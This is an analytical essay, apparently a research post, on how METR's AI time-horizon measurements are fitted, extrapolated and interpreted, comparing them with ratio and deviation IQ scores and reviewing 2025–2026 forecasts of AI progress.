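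The two curves nearly agree on tasks of around five hours. Beyond that, the shallower curve falls more slowly and reaches 50% later, so failures on tasks of a few minutes add three hours to the horizon. If the suite had more long tasks, the results on them would limit how much the curve could shift. Barry found a large effect only for Opus 4.6, the system whose horizon is closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

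Binet's method avoided this problem by giving the child full credit for everything below the examiner's starting level, so a careless slip on a much easier item could not affect her mental age. In Barry's altered data, Opus 4.6 likewise gets full credit for every task shorter than 15 minutes.

Another solution is to use the same slope for every system. With the slope fixed, each extra success can only raise a system's horizon. The shared slope also predicted held-back results best. Barry also tried multiplying every predicted chance of success by 0.995, which allows for one failure in 200 even on trivial tasks. He based the figure on research in which people failed trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts. His other remedies use curves that approach 100% more slowly, or a fitting method that gives less weight to surprising results.

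Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable methods, and its 80% horizon varied by a factor of two. The alternatives mostly gave recent systems shorter 50% horizons and longer 80% horizons than METR's curve did.

The misfit may arise because tasks that take a few seconds and the longer HCAST tasks differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones. A single slope fitted to both is then too steep for one group and too shallow for the other, which might also affect the trend in horizons over time.

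### Horizons at 80 and 99 per cent

Toby Ord's constant-failure-rate model, in which the 50% horizon is a half-life, gives fixed ratios between horizons at different success rates:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task and h is the system's 50% horizon. Setting the chance of success to 80% gives an 80% horizon of t = 0.32h, and setting it to 99% gives a 99% horizon of t = 0.014h. Under this model, these ratios are the same for every system.

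GPT-5's 80% horizon on the original suite was 25 minutes, according to tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*, or 18 per cent of its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. A METR curve through those two points can be extended to other success rates and compared with Ord's model:

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 hours 18 minutes | 12 hours 31 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
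| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 29 seconds |

GPT-5 does worse than Ord's model predicts on tasks shorter than its 50% horizon and better on longer ones. The 95% interval for its 80% horizon runs from 8 to 65 minutes, which includes the model's prediction of 44 minutes, so this result alone is weak evidence against the model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concludes from the same pattern across many systems that the failure rate probably falls during a task.

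His change of mind followed an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted Weibull curves. These add one number, κ, to the constant-rate model:

chance of success = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

The number s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Zhao gives Hamilton's values as 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The 80% horizon would then be 15 to 28 per cent of the 50% horizon for the models, and only about 5 per cent for people. With a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, METR's contractors would have an 80% horizon of about four minutes. This doesn't necessarily mean that skilled programmers are unreliable at five-minute jobs, because the human failure rate would also look high at first and low later if contractors gave up early to earn more on another task.

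Zhao showed that a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same pattern. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks are hard, with a failure rate that gives a 50% horizon of 20 minutes, and half are easy, with a failure rate that gives a 50% horizon of 10 hours. The overall success rate then falls to 80% at about 14 minutes and to 50% at about 73 minutes. The 80% horizon is 19 per cent of the 50% horizon, close to GPT-5's 18 per cent. The AI completes few of the hard tasks that are longer than an hour or two, so most successes at those lengths come from the easy tasks.

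The ratio also differs between systems. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, compared with 2 hours 53 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, compared with 32 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* attributes the gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons to a flatter success curve, caused by its unusually good performance on longer tasks. Its longer 50% horizon would not have helped a user who needed reliable work on half-hour tasks.

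Errors in the human times make 80% horizons look shorter than they are. Some tasks labelled as 20 minutes take people an hour, and when a system fails them, the failures lower its estimated reliability on short tasks in METR's fit. Barry roughly estimates that correcting for this would raise 80% horizons by 20 per cent, though he could not rule out anything from no change to a 50 per cent increase.

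For 99% horizons, the choice of curve matters more than the data. GPT-5's 99% horizon would be two minutes if its failure rate were constant per minute of task length, and 29 seconds on METR's curve. If GPT-5 also failed one trivial task in 200 for reasons unrelated to length, METR's curve with the same slope would give about 13 seconds. If it failed one in 100, it would have no 99% horizon, and neither would a person who made careless mistakes at that rate.

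## What ratios and exponential trends can support

A four-year-old who does as well as the typical six-year-old has a ratio IQ of 150. Stern expected the quotient to stay roughly constant as a child grows. If it does, this child's mental age will be 12 at age eight, 18 at twelve and 24 at sixteen. The last figure is useless as a forecast, because the typical 24-year-old scores about the same as the typical 16-year-old. It is also higher than the top mental age on Terman and Merrill's 1937 test, 22 years 10 months.

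The forecast assumes proportional growth. For it to hold, a child who has gained six years of mental age in four years must keep gaining a year and a half every year, and a single test at age four can't show that she will. She might instead keep a constant two-year lead, which would give her a mental age of 18 at sixteen and a ratio IQ of about 112.

Proportional growth is a defensible assumption for schoolchildren. In Schulz and Nicewander's hypothetical school, if age is taken as grade plus five, a pupil who is always one unit of ability ahead of the average has a ratio IQ of about 112 in first grade, 114 in fifth and 112 in twelfth. Her IQ stays steady because her lead, measured in years, grows roughly in proportion to her age. This pattern lasts through all twelve grades but breaks down once average performance levels off.

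Forecasts of AI time horizons assume that the horizon grows by the same factor over equal periods of time. They have much better support than the projection from one childhood test, because METR has measured systems released over more than seven years. But they also extend a pattern beyond the range where anyone has checked it.

### How fast horizons have doubled

The doubling time in the March 2025 paper was 207 days, or about seven months. Kinniment and colleagues put it at 3.6 months in November 2026. To convert a doubling time into a yearly growth factor, divide 12 by the doubling time in months and raise 2 to the power of the result.

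Two estimates fall in between. Greenblatt (2025) calculated separate rates for 2024 and the first part of 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Moss (2026) estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, using the systems in Time Horizon 1.1 up to GPT-5.2.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
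| March 2025 paper, systems since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 only | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, up to GPT-5.2 | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Small differences in the doubling time compound into large differences in projected horizons. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Over five years, horizons would grow about 200-fold if they doubled every 240 days and about 2,000-fold if they doubled every 166 days.

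METR also compared the exponential with other curves. For systems released between 2019 and March 2025, the exponential fitted far better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve because the growth in horizons hasn't slowed, and data from before a slowdown are of very little use for estimating where the curve would level off.

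### Claims that survive a change of scale

We can't tell from the data whether hours, doublings or some other unit measures ability in equal steps, so we should ask which claims about ability stay true under every order-preserving transformation of the scale.

| Claim | Scale it needs |
|---|---|
| The newer system is more capable | Any scale that ranks systems correctly |
| The best system reached eight-hour tasks in February | Any scale that ranks systems correctly |
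| Ability rose faster this year than last year | An interval scale |
| The newer system is twice as capable | A ratio scale |

Relabelling the axis doesn't change the date in the second row, because it moves the system and the eight-hour mark together. If the system passes the mark in February on a scale of hours, it also passes it in February on a scale of doublings. Someone who wants to know when AI will manage tasks of a certain length can therefore ignore most of the argument about units. They still have to choose a scale on which to extend the trend, but a straight line on a log axis is useful for this if the points have kept falling on it, regardless of what a doubling means.

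The doubling time is a sound statement about hours of human work, but people misuse it when they treat it as a statement about ability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) attributes to METR the finding that AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months, when METR actually found that the tasks AI could complete were getting twice as long.

Saying that one AI system is "twice as good" as another requires a scale with a true zero. Suppose we measure ability as the number of doublings above a one-minute horizon. A system with a one-hour horizon then scores 5.9 and a system with a two-hour horizon scores 6.9, an improvement of 17 per cent. If we count doublings from a one-second horizon instead, the scores are 11.8 and 12.8, an improvement of 8 per cent. Measured in hours, the improvement is 100 per cent, yet all three descriptions fit the same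 test results.

Claims that progress is accelerating require a scale with equal steps, though not a true zero. If four systems released a year apart had horizons of 1, 2, 8 and 64 hours, the horizon would double once in the first year, twice in the second and three times in the third, so progress would accelerate even on a log scale. But longer tasks may stop getting much harder for AI, so that going from 2 hours to 8, or from 8 to 64, takes no more added ability than going from 1 to 2. Ability could then have risen by the same amount every year.

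EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) covers METR's analysis of AECI, an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models. The 1.9-fold figure, which got a lot of attention in November 2026, is the ratio of two slopes. It would stay the same if Anthropic moved the index's zero or changed the size of its unit throughout, but the ratio for ability itself would differ if a point near the top of the index represents a smaller gain in ability than a point lower down.

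### From 27 hours to a month of work

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and forecast that AI would reach a one-month horizon (167 hours of work) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

By November 2026 the best public models had reached a time horizon of 27 hours on METR's new tasks with checkable answers. A month of work is 6.2 times as long, or 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach a one-month horizon 9.5 months later, in early September 2027, well before the start of the range in the 2025 paper.

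The calculation assumes that each further doubling requires the same gain in ability as past doublings did. The table below keeps the growth of ability constant and changes only the gain required for each further doubling.

| Ability needed per doubling | Time per doubling | Time to 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much as now | 1.8 months | 4.7 months | April 2027 |
| As much as now | 3.6 months | 9.5 months | September 2027 |
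| Twice as much as now | 7.2 months | 19 months | June 2028 |

AI progress is the same in every row, but on a plot of horizons the first row would look like a sudden take-off and the last like a return to the old seven-month trend. People would probably attribute the change to a new training method or a shortage of chips, when the only cause was a flat or steep stretch in the conversion from human time to difficulty.

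Nguyen and Fithian found one nearly flat stretch, between 2 and 30 minutes, and they see no reason why longer tasks should stay on METR's straight line. The fit mostly smooths over a bend in the middle of the range because tasks on both sides constrain the line, but a bend at the far end would have tasks on only one side.

They also propose a plot that is less easily distorted. It shows each system's estimated chance of success at seven fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against its release date. On this plot, the step from a 4-minute horizon to a 15-minute one looks small, as it should if tasks in that range are about equally hard. However, exponential growth is harder to see.

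Errors in the horizon itself change the forecast less. ErnestScribbler found that a consistent error in the human times could make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That error of 1.2 doublings would move the forecast date by about four months in either direction. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% delays the date by about eight months, if the 80% horizon stays at a fifth of the 50% horizon.

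The starting point is also a problem. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a horizon of about an hour when it came out in February 2025. Reaching 27 hours by November 2026 takes 4.75 doublings, or one every four to four and a half months, which is slower than one every 3.6 months. One possible reason is that the new tasks give systems shorter horizons than the old ones did, in which case the two figures aren't on the same scale. At the slower rate, the one-month horizon would arrive after about 11 months.

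Even if a forecast of a one-month horizon proved correct, it would be unclear what a system with that horizon could do. METR notes that most months-long human projects involve collaboration, while its tasks are all self-contained and involve no interaction with people. A long horizon could mean that the system can complete a long project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do so entirely alone. METR says its tasks don't determine which interpretation is right.

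### One version of Claude against everything before it

Lewis argues against treating time horizons as a measure of capability. After METR's correction in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719, a gain of 426 minutes. If minutes measure ability in equal steps, this one update was a bigger advance than all the progress from the invention of the computer to Opus 4.5.

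He anticipates the complaint that Opus 4.6 was an unusually strong release with a very uncertain horizon. The step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also larger than everything before it, on both the 50% and the 80% horizon. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Any quantity that keeps doubling behaves like this, because each doubling adds as much as the total so far.

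METR can reply that it plots the logarithm of the horizon. On that scale, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2's two seconds and Opus 4.5. An increase a tenth as large as all the earlier growth is a lot for two and a half months, but not absurd. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the step could have been anything from 0.1 to 3.8 doublings, even if the horizon of Opus 4.5 were exact. METR can also say that its forecasts concern the length of tasks, and 719 minutes really is more than twice 293.

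The reply works, but anyone who uses the log axis to avoid Lewis's conclusion has accepted that steady doubling means steady growth in ability, and so can't cite the same plot as evidence that ability is growing exponentially. Lewis also points out that the usual caveats don't help, such as that real work is five times harder than METR's tasks or that systems need a higher success rate to be useful. Dividing every horizon by five still leaves the last step larger than all the earlier ones combined. Only a transformation that changes the relative sizes of the gaps, such as taking logarithms, can change that.

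### Whether progress sped up in 2024

The original paper contained the first hint of a speed-up. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and suggested that the trend since 2024 might be faster.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the idea on four measures: the logarithm of METR's horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a machine learning benchmark. It fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola. It compared the curves by fitting each one to the early data, measuring how well it predicted the following six months, then adding the next data point and repeating.

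Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, partly because frequent releases can make progress look faster, and the conclusion held in all of them. Several other curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the new rate of progress is uncertain.

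WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up.

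Lewis thinks the way METR joined its task suites might explain the change. He suspects HCAST tasks separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than the single-step software actions do. If a system's chance of getting a single step right rises from 95 to 97 per cent, its chance of getting 20 such steps right in a row rises from 36 to 54 per cent. If ability grows steadily, scores will rise slowly while systems are working through the short tasks, which separate them less sharply, and faster once they reach the long ones.

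In support of his explanation, Lewis notes that systems' total scores start to rise faster at about 25 per cent, where the short tasks run out. When Kwa and colleagues excluded the short tasks, they found that growth from 2023 to 2025 was about 20 per cent faster than growth from 2019 to 2025 on the full suite. This fits Lewis's explanation, but it also fits a real acceleration in the later years. The comparison can't separate the two because systems from before 2023 fail nearly all the longer tasks, so a trend without the short tasks can cover only the later period.

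The timing counts somewhat against him. None of the single-step actions takes people longer than 30 seconds, and GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, so the best systems had passed the join before 2024. Greenblatt's estimates fell from 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025, when the best horizons were far beyond the join. The short tasks still influence the fitted curves, though, so the join could have affected the trend for some time after systems passed it.

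The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes probably explains little of the change in pace, even though the best systems crossed it at around the time the pace changed. The Rasch abilities that Nguyen and Fithian plotted nearly coincide with METR's log horizons, so the two should show much the same change. This doesn't answer Lewis's objection, because the Rasch model assumes that all tasks separate stronger from weaker systems equally well.

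The agreement between METR's horizons and Epoch's index is less persuasive because the two may share a flaw. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared in 2024, and Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onward separate systems about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. Reasoning tests given to reasoning models may have entered both measures at about the same time. Lewis also cites WeirdML as support, since it is a single benchmark that doesn't join different tests together, and it shows no acceleration.

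The doubling time of horizons on METR's tasks fell, and a forecaster can use that fact without settling the dispute. It is still unclear whether ability itself began to grow faster. A good test would be to run old and new systems on a suite whose tasks distinguish stronger from weaker systems equally well at every length.

### Trend shapes that the data cannot separate

Moss asked whether METR's data can show that the doubling time is constant. His model jointly estimates task difficulty, system ability and the trend over time, and he tried four shapes for the trend. One has a constant doubling time, two (a quadratic and a power law) allow the doubling time to shrink, and the fourth is an S-curve on which ability levels off.

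All four fitted about equally well, and their scores for predicting left-out data hardly differed. The forecasts they gave for the 50% horizon were very different:

| Trend | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
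| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The dates at which the three rising trends reach a one-month horizon span ten months, and the dates for a 125-year horizon span more than two and a half years. The intervals are also too narrow, as Moss acknowledges, because he treated the human times as exact. He also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date, but the data put almost no constraint on that date. The data did provide some evidence against a lengthening doubling time, at least in the power-law model.

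Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's 2025 paper, replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of these curves would fit the earlier years badly. He guessed that a constant doubling time and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. Moss then refitted the curves to all the data and found that their scores were even closer together. None of the smooth curves fits the bend in 2024 well, so adding older systems doesn't help much in choosing between them.

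Moss's model also assumes that difficulty increases linearly with the logarithm of human time. If that relationship stops being linear beyond the longest tasks, any of his four shapes for the ability trend would produce a different horizon trend from the one his model predicts.

### The case for shorter and shorter doublings

Faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons is an important part of the forecasts made by the AI Futures Project, a group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. One argument for such growth is that an artificial general intelligence would arguably have an infinite time horizon. Doubling at a constant rate would never reach it, so if such a system is ever to exist, the doubling time must at some point start to shrink and keep shrinking. METR calls this a good argument, but says there is little data on how quickly the doubling time will shrink.

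A small change makes an enormous difference in the long run. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then 3.6 ÷ 0.1 = 36 months. Starting from 27 hours, and counting a year of work as 2,000 hours:

| Each doubling takes | Month of work | Year of work | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
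| The same time as the last | 9.5 months | 22 months | Never |
| 5 per cent less | 9.1 months | 20 months | 6 years |
| 10 per cent less | 8.7 months | 17 months | 3 years |

The forecast dates for a one-month horizon differ by less than four weeks, which is far too little to detect when horizons are as uncertain as METR's longest ones. So a forecaster could be right about when the horizon will reach one month and still not know whether it will become infinite in three years or never.

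Horizons can shoot up while ability keeps rising at its old pace, so the argument from infinite horizons is more about the scale than about AI. A separate argument is that AI is starting to speed up AI research, which would make ability itself grow faster. A plot of horizons can't show whether a sharp rise comes from the scale or from faster growth in ability.

The group has become less reliant on horizons over the past year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. The update forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought this would require from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed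 him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months, and it came from his judgement of a single model. His median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August the group preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, instead of time horizons. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the extra speed is 0.5, and the group estimates how quickly that extra speed doubles. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described two "huge weaknesses" in extrapolating horizons: nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how much faster than exponential the trend should be. Extrapolating uplift avoids having to guess what a three-year task means, although uplift is itself difficult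 to measure.

In November the group brought its forecasts forward again because of evidence that AI was speeding up research. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such an AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

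### How earlier forecasts turned out

Extending the seven-month doubling trend from Claude Sonnet 3.7's one-hour horizon would have given a forecast of about eight hours by November 2026. The best public models reached 27 hours, about 1.8 doublings more.

Others expected faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50 per cent faster than the historical rate, and that the very large jumps he had thought possible had not happened.

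Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how a single measurement can mislead. In January, the best system had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but her median forecast was 24 hours because recent progress might be faster. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. Then METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In March she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and guessed that systems would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

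METR's figure of 27 hours in November is close to her January median and nearly two doublings below her March guess. The comparison isn't quite fair to the March forecast, because METR had changed its tasks, the year wasn't over, and she had evidence besides one measured horizon. AI agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, which would have taken people weeks or months, and she thought they already had horizons above 100 hours on such precisely specified projects. Still, her modest adjustment to a long trend in January was more accurate than the large one she made in March after a very uncertain measurement.

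*AI 2027* also forecast faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. A score like this that compares dates can stay the same when the scale for measuring AI ability changes. If a forecaster expects AI to reach some level in six months and it takes nine, the pace was two thirds of the forecast on any scale.

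Most people outside that group made the opposite mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated it the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd's own extrapolation of the trend to the end of 2026. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

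In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects that all this evidence compares forecasts with benchmarks, and that forecasts do far worse against real work. He estimated METR-style horizons for recent models from their scores on Epoch's index, then compared them with the results OpenAI and Google report on internal research tasks. He estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best system in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so those figures are about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

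Two facts make a gap of that size less surprising. METR had already found horizons up to 100 times shorter in some kinds of computer work than in software, and Naam's 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from another index. If the ratio between horizons on benchmark tasks and real tasks stayed fixed, internal horizons would double as often as METR's but reach each length later. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 133 is a delay of about two years.

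Naam's claim about growth is more damaging. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, so the delay would be getting longer. Four months is a short period, and staff may hand over harder work as the systems improve, which would slow the growth of the internal figure. But if the pattern lasts, forecasters can't use a doubling time from METR's tasks to predict real work, even after correcting for the lower starting point.

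## Scores based on spread rather than on typical time

Psychologists fixed the ratio IQ by accounting for how widely children's results vary. The typical result alone doesn't show how unusual it is to beat it by a given amount. If the typical expert takes eight hours to do a task, finishing in four is extraordinary when nearly everyone takes between seven and nine hours, but only good when times range from two hours to 32.

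### Why the same ratio IQ could be common or rare

Terman adjusted his items until the median quotient was close to 100 at every age from 4 to 14, according to *The Stanford Revision of the Binet-Simon Scale*. This procedure did not keep the spread around the median constant. On the 1937 Stanford-Binet, the standard deviation of ratio IQs was about 12.5 points at age six and about 20 at age twelve.

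A ratio IQ of 125 therefore put a six-year-old two standard deviations above the average, in the top 2 per cent. A twelve-year-old with the same IQ was only 1.25 standard deviations above the average, in the top 11 per cent. A school that put everyone above 125 in a special class would have picked more than four times as large a share of its twelve-year-olds as of its six-year-olds. A child who scored 125 at six and kept the same rank would have scored 140 at twelve.

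The deviation IQ removes the problem by dividing by the spread:

z = (result − average of the reference group) ÷ standard deviation of the reference group

deviation IQ = 100 + 15z

The six-year-old now scores 130 and the twelve-year-old 119.

The score depends on who is in the reference group. Time magazine reported that Terman and Merrill's investigators tried out the 1937 questions on about 3,000 schoolchildren. They avoided schools in tenement neighbourhoods and expensive suburban academies, and dropped a group of Colorado preschoolers who had scored too high. Leaving out both extremes narrows the spread, which makes unusual children look more unusual than they are. If the true standard deviation is 16 points and the testers measure 14, a child 32 points above the average gets a deviation IQ of 134 instead of 130.

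### An AI system in a distribution of experts

Calculating a deviation score for an AI system requires results from many people on the same tasks under the same time limit. Suppose 40 per cent of experts finish a task within eight hours, and an AI system succeeds in 80 per cent of its eight-hour runs. The average expert's log-odds of success are −0.41 and the system's are 1.39, so the system is 1.79 ahead. If the experts' log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.2, then z = 1.79 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.5. This puts the system at about the 93rd percentile of experts, with a deviation score of 122.

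This treats the overall pass rate of 40 per cent as the average expert's own chance. With a spread of 1.2, her chance would really be nearer 38 per cent, which raises z only to about 1.6. A mistake about the spread does more damage:

| Spread of experts' log-odds | z | Percentile | Deviation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 99.9th | 145 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 93rd | 122 |
| 2.4 | 0.75 | 77th | 111 |

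Results on a single task can't show which row is right, because 40 per cent of experts will finish whether each has a 40 per cent chance or 40 per cent always succeed and the others never do. To tell these cases apart, evaluators have to give each expert several tasks.

METR did not collect its data to measure how much people's times vary. With four timings of a task, which is typical, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from a little over half the measured value to almost four times it. Most of the long tasks have no timings. Pooling the tasks helps, and ErnestScribbler's analysis implies that people's times differ by a factor of roughly 2.3. If the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, about a sixth of people would finish a typical eight-hour task in less than three and a half hours, and another sixth would need more than 18 hours. Some of that variation comes from good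 and bad days rather than lasting differences between people. The estimate also excludes everyone who gave up.

An older method does not use log-odds. In 1925 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests* that testers assume ability follows a bell curve within each age group and use the curve's standard deviation as the unit. Testers then place each question at the point on the curve that matches the share of children who get it right.

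Evaluators could place tasks on a curve of expert ability in the same way. A task that 10 per cent of experts can finish is 1.28 standard deviations above their average, and one that 5 per cent can finish is 1.64 above it. A system that usually completes the first kind of task but usually fails the second would rank between the 90th and 95th percentiles of experts. This works only if the tasks that most experts fail also tend to be hard for AI systems. A system has no clear place on the curve if it solves a task that only 5 per cent of experts can do but fails one that nearly all of them can do.

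### Contests with the same clock

Programming contests come closest to providing such a distribution. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had entered a system in the online track of the International Olympiad in Informatics, with the same limits on time and submissions as the human contestants. Five of the 330 human contestants scored higher, which put the system at about the 98th percentile. An OpenAI system had reached the 49th percentile on the previous year's problems. On a deviation scale, that is a rise from 100 to about 131 in a year.

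The reference group is the best school-age programmers from each country, so a score of 100 already represents skill far above the typical programmer's. Contest problems are also short and precisely specified. And a company can run many copies of its system in parallel during the five hours of a contest day, so an equal time limit doesn't mean equal effort.

The length of the time limit also matters. METR's 2024 RE-Bench study gave AI agents and human experts the same time budgets. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. A percentile among experts therefore means little without the time limit, just as a deviation IQ means little without the age group.

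The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) compares people and AI systems without a common time limit. It adds nine levels of human test-taker, from the average person to committees of experts, to a large table of AI benchmark scores. A single scale didn't work because most people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly but do no better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many AI systems show the opposite pattern. The paper therefore estimates four abilities for each test-taker.

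The best systems scored above every human level in scientific knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, experts in the field score 81 per cent and the best system scores 95. Skilled non-experts score 22 per cent, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers. On abstract puzzles, the best systems had probably passed the average person but not the experts.

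The positions of the human levels are fragile. Only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, so the lab had to add assumptions, such as that an expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything. Four of the statistical model's ten runs placed the human levels differently, with the best systems still below the average person on the puzzles. The method also doesn't include the spread within each level, so it can place a system between the average expert and the top performer but can't give its percentile among experts.

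### How standardised scores hide growth

A child who develops normally has a deviation IQ of 100 at both six and twelve. She has learned a lot in between, but so have the children she is compared with. The deviation score is therefore useful for deciding who needs help, but it doesn't measure how much a child has learned.

Economists who compare school test scores across grades run into a related problem. They usually rescale the scores to have a standard deviation of 1 within each grade, which hides any change in the spread of scores from one grade to the next. Nielsen (2023) examined this in *The Variance of Achievement Increases During Childhood*, a paper for a conference of the US National Bureau of Economic Research. He used a survey that followed American children into adulthood and gave them the same mathematics and reading questions at every age from 5 to 14.

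Nielsen scored each child by the later outcome their answers predicted, such as finishing college or earning a certain wage at 25, rather than by the number of correct answers. Questions whose answers better predicted that outcome therefore got more weight. He also split the questions into two groups and compared the resulting scores to separate real differences between children from measurement error.

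The standard deviation of these scores was 50 to 400 per cent larger in grades seven and eight than in kindergarten and the year before it. A lead of one standard deviation at thirteen therefore corresponds to a much larger advantage in later life than the same lead at five. When Nielsen standardised the scores by grade, the average gap between white and black children showed no clear trend. In outcome units, it roughly doubled by eighth grade, when it corresponded to a difference of 15 to 20 per cent in income at 25. When he repeated an earlier study of family income, the standardised scores gave some evidence that income matters more for younger children, but the scores in outcome units showed much larger effects on older children.

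Nielsen's result does not necessarily contradict the IRT studies, which had mostly found that the spread of ability stays constant or shrinks. The two approaches measure spread in different units, and a constant spread in log-odds can become a growing spread in dollars. Nielsen's units are easier to interpret than standard deviations, but the size of the growth depends on which outcome he uses. The spread grew by about 50 per cent with years of schooling and by far more with wages or income. Some of the increases shrank or disappeared when he tied outcomes to total scores instead of individual answers.

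An AI system has no age, so whether a deviation score hides its progress depends on the reference group. Scores rise as systems improve if the reference group is a fixed set of experts, but if it is the other systems released in the same year, the average stays at 100 however fast the field advances. Scores based on same-year systems would help customers choose between current products, but they wouldn't show forecasters how much the field had improved.

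A reference group of AI systems also changes with every release. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. Suppose a system scores 150 on the index, and the systems of the past year average 140 with a standard deviation of 7. Its deviation score is 121. If the average rises by 14 points over the next year, the deviation score drops to 91 even though the system hasn't changed.

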